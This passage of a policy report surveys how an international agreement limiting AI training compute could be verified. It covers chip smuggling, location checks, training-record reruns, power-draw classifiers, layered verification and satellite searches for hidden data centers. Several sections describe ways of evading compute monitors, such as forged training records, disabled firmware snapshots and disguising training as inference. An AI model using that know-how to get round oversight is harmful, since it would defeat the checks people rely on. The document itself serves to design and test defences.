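The United States is trying to slow Chinese chip production by restricting chipmaking equipment. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to China. ASML, which makes such machines, expects to earn about 20% of its 2026 revenue there. Lawmakers softened the bill to let companies service restricted machines already in China with American permission, Eastland reports. BIS has also discouraged the use of Chinese chips, warning in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export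 rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

These measures may keep production concentrated for longer, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chip companies might need five and a half to eight years to develop built-in metering and get it into enough chips, and that the current concentration may not last much longer than that. A registry that began before metering was ready would have to rely on factory records and need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

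### Estimates of smuggling

A factory record shows who first bought a chip. Export controls assume that someone can check what happens after the sale, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls provide no means of doing so. Smugglers exploit this by selling chips to a company in a permitted country, which then sends them to China.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave little evidence, so researchers have to infer the total from the cases that come to light.

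Criminal cases suggest that the low end is too low for the years since. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. The actual number could be well below that, because smugglers charge more than the list price and often sell complete servers. Prosecutors also still have to prove the charges. A November 2025 indictment described smuggling routes through Thailand and Malaysia.

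A US senator's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the same assumed price, eight such deals would amount to about 27,000 chips. Adding this to the figure from the March case could count some chips twice.

If the median estimate for 2024 is about right, smugglers moved the equivalent of 0.7% of today's 20.2 million leading AI chips that year. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, they could together perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, about 11 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B, though smuggled chips probably go to many buyers.

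Unlike Iraq's undeclared buildings, a smuggled chip would usually be in the registry, because somebody bought it legally, but the registry would list the wrong owner and country. Inspectors would have to keep checking chips after delivery to find such errors.

Investigations uncovered the known cases. To encourage more people to come forward, a bill that has passed the Senate would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected because of their information, and would require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An international inspectorate could adopt similar rules, although informants in government data centers would face much greater risks than losing their jobs.

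### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could show whether a chip has left the region where it is supposed to be. It uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret digital key in the chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signed request containing a new random number.
3. The chip checks the server's signature, signs the random number with its own secret key and sends it back.
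4. The server checks the chip's signature against the public key and measures how long the answer took.

The response time then limits how far away the chip can be:

**maximum distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2**

Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, or 500 if the signal went through fiber. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. An answer after 40 milliseconds is much less useful, because it could come from China or from a slow network in Singapore. Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Using servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location.

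A fast response proves that something with the chip's secret key was nearby at that moment. Someone who extracted the key could leave a cheap device in Singapore to respond to requests while the chip was used in China. Chips that are switched off, or in a military data center with no outside connection, don't respond at all, so inspectors would have to visit or find another way to account for them. Even a correct location would not show who was using the chip or whether it was training a forbidden model.

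Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, must use the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says it combines data from the servers with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that it is a small program on the customer's servers, with no GPS receiver in the chip and no remote off switch. The data goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and customers can use the data to show US auditors that they comply.

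*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers to check that their chips are still there. The monitored chips make up only about 0.5% of the world's leading AI chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or punish customers who ignore it. The companies most likely to install the software are also the least likely to be smuggling chips.

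The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and chipmakers would have to report credible signs of diversion. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland notes that an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but Nvidia's own requirement makes this harder to argue.

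### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can rent chips in another country does not need to smuggle them. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips for their foreign subsidiaries, but appeared to let them rent computing time from others. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

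BIS addressed this with a rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies from China and the other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. At about 16,000 TPP per chip, this is 750 H100s. On the opening section's assumptions, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 750 H100s would take a little over four months, so a fairly large training run could stay under the threshold.

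The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads, to stop operators from splitting the work among several sites. It also applies to chips already abroad. If an operator starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires a license. Operators that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt if someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

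Suppliers have to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This puts pressure on data centers that BIS could not easily inspect. However, the checks depend on ownership records, which a front company can falsify.

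The rule may not survive a court challenge in its present form. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such services but has not become law. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already made some of these rentals illegal, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats that claim as contestable. Nvidia has asked Congress to give the new rule a clear legal basis.

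Some host countries are starting to collect their own information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An international registry could use these figures to check sellers' reports.

### Whether one-sided controls help a shared agreement

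*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield's description of the US export controls as the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime". Negotiators can build on the controls because total processing performance (TPP) is a workable unit for a treaty, suppliers are learning to check who their customers' customers are, and smugglers are testing location software more severely than a laboratory could.

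But the controls also make honest declarations harder. If China joined a registry, it would have to list its smuggled chips, which could expose the sellers to prosecution and cut off the supply. Chinese companies would therefore have a strong reason to leave those chips out. The parties could agree on an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, but American prosecutors and members of Congress would probably object.

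Trust in the tools is another difficulty. Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence to satisfy American auditors, and China is unlikely to let it run in its military data centers. IFP recommends developing verification hardware openly so that independent experts can check it for hidden weaknesses.

The controls could still give Washington something to offer. India accepted safeguards on more of its reactors in return for nuclear trade, and the United States could similarly offer China better chips if China let inspectors monitor them. The offer would work only while Chinese companies wanted American chips, and it loses value as Huawei's chips improve. Congress may also block it. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defense package, would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It could also make it harder for later administrations to loosen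 the rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. American negotiators would then need Congress's agreement to promise China more chips.

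## Checking what declared chips are used for

A chip registry can show where a chip is and who owns it. Inspectors under an agreement that limits training also need to know what the chip has been doing, and its owner won't want them to see valuable models or data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a way to check the first without revealing the second. (Chinchilla was a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

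### Snapshots, records and reruns

Shavit's scheme relies on weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A model's weights at any moment result from all its training up to then, so they are evidence of how someone has used the chip. The checks go in this order:

1. While a chip works, its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory. It stores the snapshot as a hash, a short code that changes if the weights change and that nobody can turn back into the weights.
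2. The owner keeps a record of each training run. This includes the data in the order the model received them, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the stored hashes. For each hash, the owner must identify the training run that produced those weights.
4. Computers that both sides trust rerun parts of that training. They start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The inspectors learn only whether the two match.

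If a company trains a forbidden model on its declared chips, the snapshots will contain weights that belong to no permitted run. Reporting the run truthfully would reveal its size, and refusing to explain the snapshots would itself break the agreement. The company could still invent a smaller, permitted run that supposedly produced the same weights. The reruns are meant to catch this, because training from one checkpoint on invented data should not produce the next checkpoint.

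Inspectors can check a training record by rerunning a random sample of it. If a record covers 1,000 stretches of training between checkpoints and 50 of them are false, 45 random reruns have about a 90% chance of including a false one. Those reruns still take 4.5% of the original computation. For a model like Llama 3.1-405B, that is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy about 550 H100s for 90 days on the opening section's assumptions. Rival governments would need a computing center of that size that they both trusted.

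The results of a rerun also may not match the original exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a skilled forger might construct false data that stays within the tolerance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tests for such forgeries among the open research problems.

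### How many chips to inspect

The sampling formula for nuclear material also works for chips. If inspectors check each chip with probability p, and n chips hold evidence of a forbidden run, the chance of finding at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, this is 63%. A large training run leaves evidence on every chip it uses, so inspectors can detect it by checking only a small fraction of chips.

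The table applies this to a declared cluster of 10,000 H100s. Inspectors who check each chip with probability 1/1,000 read about ten chips per visit. Their chance of catching a forbidden run depends on how many of the chips the run uses.

| Chips in the forbidden run | Training compute in 90 days | Chance of detection in one visit | Chips to check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 10% | about 230 |
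| 1,000 | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 63% | about 23 |
| 10,000 | about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | over 99.9% | 2 or 3 |

If inspectors checked ten chips once a month, their chance of having caught a run on 1,000 chips would be 63% after the first visit, 86% after the second and 95% after the third. But the 90-day run would be over by the third visit. Checking 23 chips per visit would raise the chance of catching it in the first month to 90%.

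These figures assume that reading a chip used in the run always exposes the run. More sampling makes inspectors more likely to pick such a chip, but it does little if the test itself is flawed. For example, a convincing forged record would explain the snapshots on all 1,000 chips, so reading all of them would be no better than reading ten.

### Assumptions that have weakened since 2023

Shavit assumed that forbidden training needs a large number of specialized chips, so inspectors could ignore consumer devices. That assumption is still reasonable for a large model trained from scratch, but the chips may no longer have to be in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that new algorithms could let developers spread frontier-scale training over scattered hardware. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements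 About AI Development*, think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. They give the example of 5,000 chips, which could contribute to a larger run.

The scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory so that nobody can collect a large number in secret. Smuggling into China and Huawei's production of its own chips have made tracking harder.

Existing chips have never met the assumption about firmware. An owner who controls a chip's firmware could stop it from taking snapshots during a forbidden run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the protections needed to prevent this, including firmware that can prove it is genuine, do not yet exist. New chips with purpose-built monitoring hardware might provide them, but the millions of chips already in use would remain a problem for years.

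### What inspectors can do without new technology

In their MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart expect most of these technical methods to need years of research. Their main finding is that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. For example, inspectors can already confirm where chips are by counting them and installing security cameras, without relying on the chips to report their own location.

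| Method | What it requires | Scher and Thiergart's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Entry to data centers | Possible immediately |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Entry and altered network equipment | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Adding a secure processor beside existing chips | Fitting a device to each chip | One version could be ready to install in under two years |
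| Rerunning declared work | Computers both sides trust | Needs an early start |
| Designing AI systems to refuse to violate agreements | Cooperation from developers | A few years for current systems, perhaps much harder for later ones |

Access is a poorer substitute when inspectors need to know how the chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as deployable now but warns that they are labor-intensive and cannot monitor chips continuously. Access is also least available at military sites, because it is what armed forces are least willing to give.

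Limits on connections between chips come closest to checking use without inspecting code. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can still answer users, because text takes up little space. Producing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at 200 bytes each, would require a link of 20 megabytes per second. To train a model with other groups, the group would have to send updates to the model's weights. A full set of updates for a model with 405 billion weights, at two bytes each, is 810 gigabytes and would take 11 hours to send over the same link. Ordinary training exchanges updates at every step, so it would become extremely slow.

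The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves. They would reach about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, which is below 10²⁴, the lowest limit Koopmanschap and Barten found in current proposals, but they would pass that limit within a year. The slow link would also matter less with training methods that exchange updates less often. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes limits on training compute and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

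Scher and Thiergart would combine these methods in what they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the owner must show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. If inspectors verified 95% of the work of 10,000 H100s, the rest would equal the output of 500 chips running full time. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁴ but not one of 10²⁵.

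### What the power supply reveals

A sensor on the power cable avoids the firmware problem because its readings do not pass through the owner's software. Researchers tested such sensors in 2026, though only on single chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, then built a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models not in its training data. The step that updates the weights was the clearest sign of training, since inference has no such step.

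Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. After they improved the classifier with examples of the other disguises, it caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four. It caught between 48% and 88% under the fourth, depending on the model, but an additional test raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, so a cheater would need more chips or more time.

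*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine measurements Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and memory use. The classifier was about 98% accurate, but it detected only 43% of training when the training was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The owner's software reports the measurements and could falsify them, a weakness that an external probe avoids.

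Both classifiers did worst against disguises that were missing from their training examples. To avoid this, Kimpson (2026) recorded only the permitted work on an H200 and built a monitor that raised an alarm at anything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*). The monitor detected all 188 periods of training that he had hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

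The monitor's reliability depends on its reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip idled, so inspectors would notice the mistake. When he included some training in it, the monitor could miss hidden training. Inspectors would have to watch the owner make the recording and occasionally test the monitor with known training, although Kimpson found that an easy test can miss a serious fault.

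This trial was much smaller than a real data center's operations. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, about 2,400 times fewer than Llama 3.1-405B, and he tested one chip at a time. One false alarm every 8.8 hours would be tolerable on a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large undeclared training run should trigger many at once. Also, an alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless scientific calculation.

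A power meter can also limit how much hidden work is possible, since every operation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues derived this limit, which in simplified form is:

**hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per operation + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation**

The energy per operation is uncertain because it depends on the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and their values. Suppose a data center declares 100 operations that may each use between 1.0 and 1.3 units of energy. Cooling and other overheads are uncertain by 10 units, and a hidden operation uses at least 0.8 units. The owner could hide up to (100 × 0.3 + 10) ÷ 0.8, or 50 operations. If inspectors rerun the declared work and narrow the energy per operation to between 1.0 and 1.05 units, the maximum falls to about 19.

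On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that power measurements alone could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use lower-precision numbers, which the chip processes faster. Reruns and other restrictions on the owner reduced the figure to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to 10,000 H100s, it would allow about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work in 90 days, more than was needed to train DeepSeek-V3. This is an upper limit, and a real cheat might manage much less, but inspectors would have to plan for it.

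### Checking models in use

An agreement might also restrict how companies run models, for instance by allowing wide release only after a model passes certain safety tests. The weights of a finished model stay the same while it answers users, so inspectors could compare the hash of a snapshot with the hash of the model that passed the tests. But the comparison would not show what users asked the model to do.

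Inspectors could check the answers by rerunning a sample of the questions. A model's output is partly random, so the owner would have to record the random numbers used along with each question. Rounding can also make the rerun differ from the original, because a tiny numerical difference can change one word and everything after it.

The number of reruns does not have to grow with the number of users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, designed but not yet built, that would record hashes of a data center's traffic. In the paper's example, if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

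Copies of a trained model are a harder problem. Training a large model takes a large cluster, but the finished model can run in many places, and Scher and Thiergart point out that monitors would have to know about every copy. They suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data center, which inspectors would watch closely. A government could defeat this by moving a copy to an exempt military site, unless the agreement also covered transfers of models.

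### Six layers and how they fail together

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They drew on the literature and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust |
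| Taps on the network between chips | Data exchanges that do not fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | Computing that the declared jobs don't account for | Probably needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that insiders know about | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
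| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations at declared or secret sites | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The last three layers need little new technology and can also reveal undeclared data centers, which a sensor in a known building cannot detect. A violation is harder to hide when more people know about it. If each of 100 insiders had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 insiders, the chance would be 33%, and a government could reduce it further by selecting them for loyalty.

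Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until research has made substantial progress, so for now verification would have to combine imperfect methods. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it 1.6% of the time (0.5^6).

The layers are unlikely to be completely independent. Taps and sensors may send their data to the same trusted computers, so one successful attack on those computers could disable both. Whistleblower programs and interviews are both less effective if the people involved are few and loyal. The table shows what happens if some layers share a weakness that makes them fail together, while each of the others still has a 50% chance of working.

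| Situation | Chance that at least one layer catches the violation |
|---|---|
| One layer | 50% |
| Six independent layers | 98% |
| 10% risk that the three technical layers fail together | 97% |
| 10% risk that all six fail together | 89% |
| 30% risk that all six fail together | 69% |

If there is a 10% risk that all layers fail together, adding more layers cannot raise the chance of detection above 90%. A weakness shared among the technical layers does much less harm, because the other three layers still work. An agreement with two very different layers may therefore be safer than one with four kinds of sensor that all report to the same computers.

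Governments can also disable several layers of verification at once. Russia ended American inspections of all its nuclear bases in a single decision. A state that expelled AI inspectors would alert other states, but under a military exemption all parties agree to give up the technical layers and the interviews at a site, which leaves only foreign intelligence and whistleblowers. Even if each still had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would miss one violation in four.

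## Searching for undeclared data centers

A power meter or a network tap is useful only in a data center that inspectors know about. If a state left a data center out of its declaration, other governments would have to find it from outside. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, published a study of how large a data center must be for anyone to expect to find it.

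### Three tasks, and the one that gets harder

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks. Monitors must stop known chips from being used to break the agreement, bring every newly made chip under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody declared. They then examine how each task changes as the compute needed for a violation falls.

Keeping known chips compliant becomes more expensive as the threshold falls, because more owners could break the rules, but the method still works because inspectors monitor each chip individually. If they have doubts about some chips, they can have them switched off and check that they stay off. Tracking a new chip from the factory is the same job whether the agreement covers clusters of 100,000 chips or 100. A very low threshold might eventually make small secret chip factories worthwhile, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that such a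 factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centers monitors would be looking for by then.

Hidden chips are harder to find in smaller data centers, which give off weaker signals and resemble many more buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search to fail first. Monitoring would then cover only the computing that owners choose to declare.

This ranking is based only on what is technically possible. The study treats the other two tasks as solvable because, in the worst case, governments could shut down whole data centers or halt chip production. Few governments would do either over a modest doubt, and smugglers already get around the controls on new chips. In practice, the other two tasks could fail for political reasons before the search reaches its technical limit.

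Tracking new chips successfully would make the search much easier. If every new chip went to a monitored site, hidden data centers could not grow, and monitors would need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began. If some chips kept going to unmonitored sites, monitors would have to keep searching indefinitely.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Six include satellite surveillance. The other two set limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP but list no method designed to find hidden facilities, although one allows challenge inspections.

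### How the signals fade

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment in proportion to its computing. Much of that equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for three sizes of data center. The worldwide counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which gives no figure for 1-megawatt data centers.

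| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment | Data centers above this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | 3% of all US commercial buildings have central chillers | No estimate |
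| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Units like those of an ordinary air conditioner | 43% of US commercial buildings have packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Smaller data centers are harder to identify from the outside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square meters but may need rows of tall cooling towers on the ground, whereas an ordinary building of that size would have at most a small unit on its roof. A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and looks ordinary from the outside.

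Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centers. Data centers draw nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, so a steady load of 10 megawatts does not prove that a site is an AI data center. A steady load of 0.1 megawatts could come from a very large number of businesses with refrigerators or telephone equipment.

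Whether satellites can find undeclared data centers depends on the agreement's compute limit. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 320,000 H100s, which would be hard to overlook at a single site, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period needs only 320, far too few for satellites to pick out. Two of the eight proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, one at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s at peak speed) and the other at 10²⁰ (about 100,000). The lower cap is close to the smallest that satellites could enforce.

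### One classifier and a small sample

Much of the evidence for a detection limit near 10 megawatts comes from a program that Joshua Clymer released in 2025, which classifies buildings in satellite images as data centers or something else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

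Four sites are too few to establish where the program stops working. None of them was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the limit could be anywhere in that range. A program that normally found half of the smallest sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 megawatts. If there were ten, a program that normally missed a quarter of such sites would still find all ten about 6% of the time.

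False alarms also matter. If a government searched a million buildings with a program that wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would have to investigate 10,000 false leads, probably to find a few real data centers.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one analysis. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities they do not disclose. The classifier is good evidence that a private researcher can find large data centers with satellite images, but it does not establish the smallest site a government could find.

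Some large sites are also harder to recognize than the table implies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its survey of data centers notes that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, although one of these data centers can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Amazon is not trying to hide these sites, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. For now, the design weakens any rule that a big data center must have big cooling equipment outside.

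### Traced chips and located chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures to estimate how much computing could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners and had located about 3 million (15% of the total) in particular data centers.

The study calls these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, in which case the number of physical chips would be different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

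Epoch AI has located a quickly growing share of the world's AI computing capacity. Its public survey started with 13 large American sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) and covered 99 sites by the end of November 2026 (Epoch AI, *Data Centers*). On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that the survey included 46% of that capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

The amount without a known location has probably grown too, even though the survey now covers a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that computing capacity had increased 2.6 times in a year. If the 20.2 million grew at that rate, the total is now about 52 million H100-equivalents. The 54% without a known location would be 28 million, up from 17 million when the survey covered 15% of the smaller total.

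The survey is also a fairly easy test, because most of the owners are not trying to hide. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports or company announcements. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images for newly cleared land and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation together.

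Once the researchers have found a site, they can estimate its size quite well. They counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on a Google building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. But they once mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for the building.

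These methods also work outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with a computing capacity of roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But a secret project would have no public announcements or permits, and Epoch AI warns that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts. Clymer's program still worked at 10 megawatts.

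### Why an untraced chip may not be hidden

Epoch AI had not traced 3.36 million H100-equivalents to a particular company, excluding the chips it assigns to Chinese customers as a group. Most of these probably have ordinary owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership lists smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, government-backed projects, and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, advertises its chips to customers and has 850 megawatts of data centers. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, that would be about 850,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the 3.36 million.

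Some chips may not be running yet. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the vendor records the sale, which can happen when a server manufacturer receives the chip. The manufacturer still has to build and deliver the server, and the customer may need weeks or months to install it.

The count of 15.7 million traced chips is also an estimate, since nobody followed each chip to its owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership explains that the researchers divided up Nvidia's sales using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. For example, they put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data center revenue at about 21% and converted that share into chips. This is a sensible way to study the industry, but a government could divert a few thousand chips without visibly changing the estimate. Smuggled chips are counted separately, with estimates ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents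 through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that might remain untraced after further investigation as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since many of the untraced chips have ordinary owners. This bound is not very reassuring, because a million H100s under one owner could exceed the limit in any of the proposed agreements within 90 days. Better sales records would lower the bound even if they never revealed a hidden data center.

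### What governments can learn without permission

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, five of which need little or no access to the suspected country: remote sensing, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. Governments already use all five for other purposes, so an AI agreement could begin with them while engineers develop better hardware.

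Remote sensing includes infrared images as well as ordinary photographs. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. They think governments could use both kinds of image within a year, but doubt that satellites could distinguish AI data centers from others. Telling them apart would require information about what is inside.

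Energy data could help estimate how much computing a site does. Wasil and colleagues compare this to how economists doubted China's growth figures because the figures did not match the country's energy use. They caution that the estimates may be accurate enough to detect only large violations.

Customs and financial records could show where the equipment went. If a region imported far more chips than its declared data centers could use, investigators would know roughly where to look. Baker and colleagues add that data centers contain many specialized parts besides AI chips, so records from the suppliers of those parts could also reveal an undeclared site.

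Whistleblowers can explain what a building is for, which photographs can't show. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A reward that large might persuade an engineer to report a secret data center, but smaller sites employ fewer people who could report them.

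Intelligence agencies have other sources, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect these to have similar limits. Intercepted communications reveal little about training, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibrations or electromagnetic signals can help with underground sites, where satellite images show little. These sensors have to be near the building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country.

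### How much combining the methods helps

Suppose a government has satellite images and electricity records for a million buildings. Checking either one alone would flag 80% of hidden data centers and 2% of ordinary buildings. If the errors are independent, the government can combine the two checks in two ways.

| Which buildings to investigate | Hidden data centers included | Ordinary buildings included |
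|---|---|---|
| Those flagged by satellite images alone | 80% | 20,000 |
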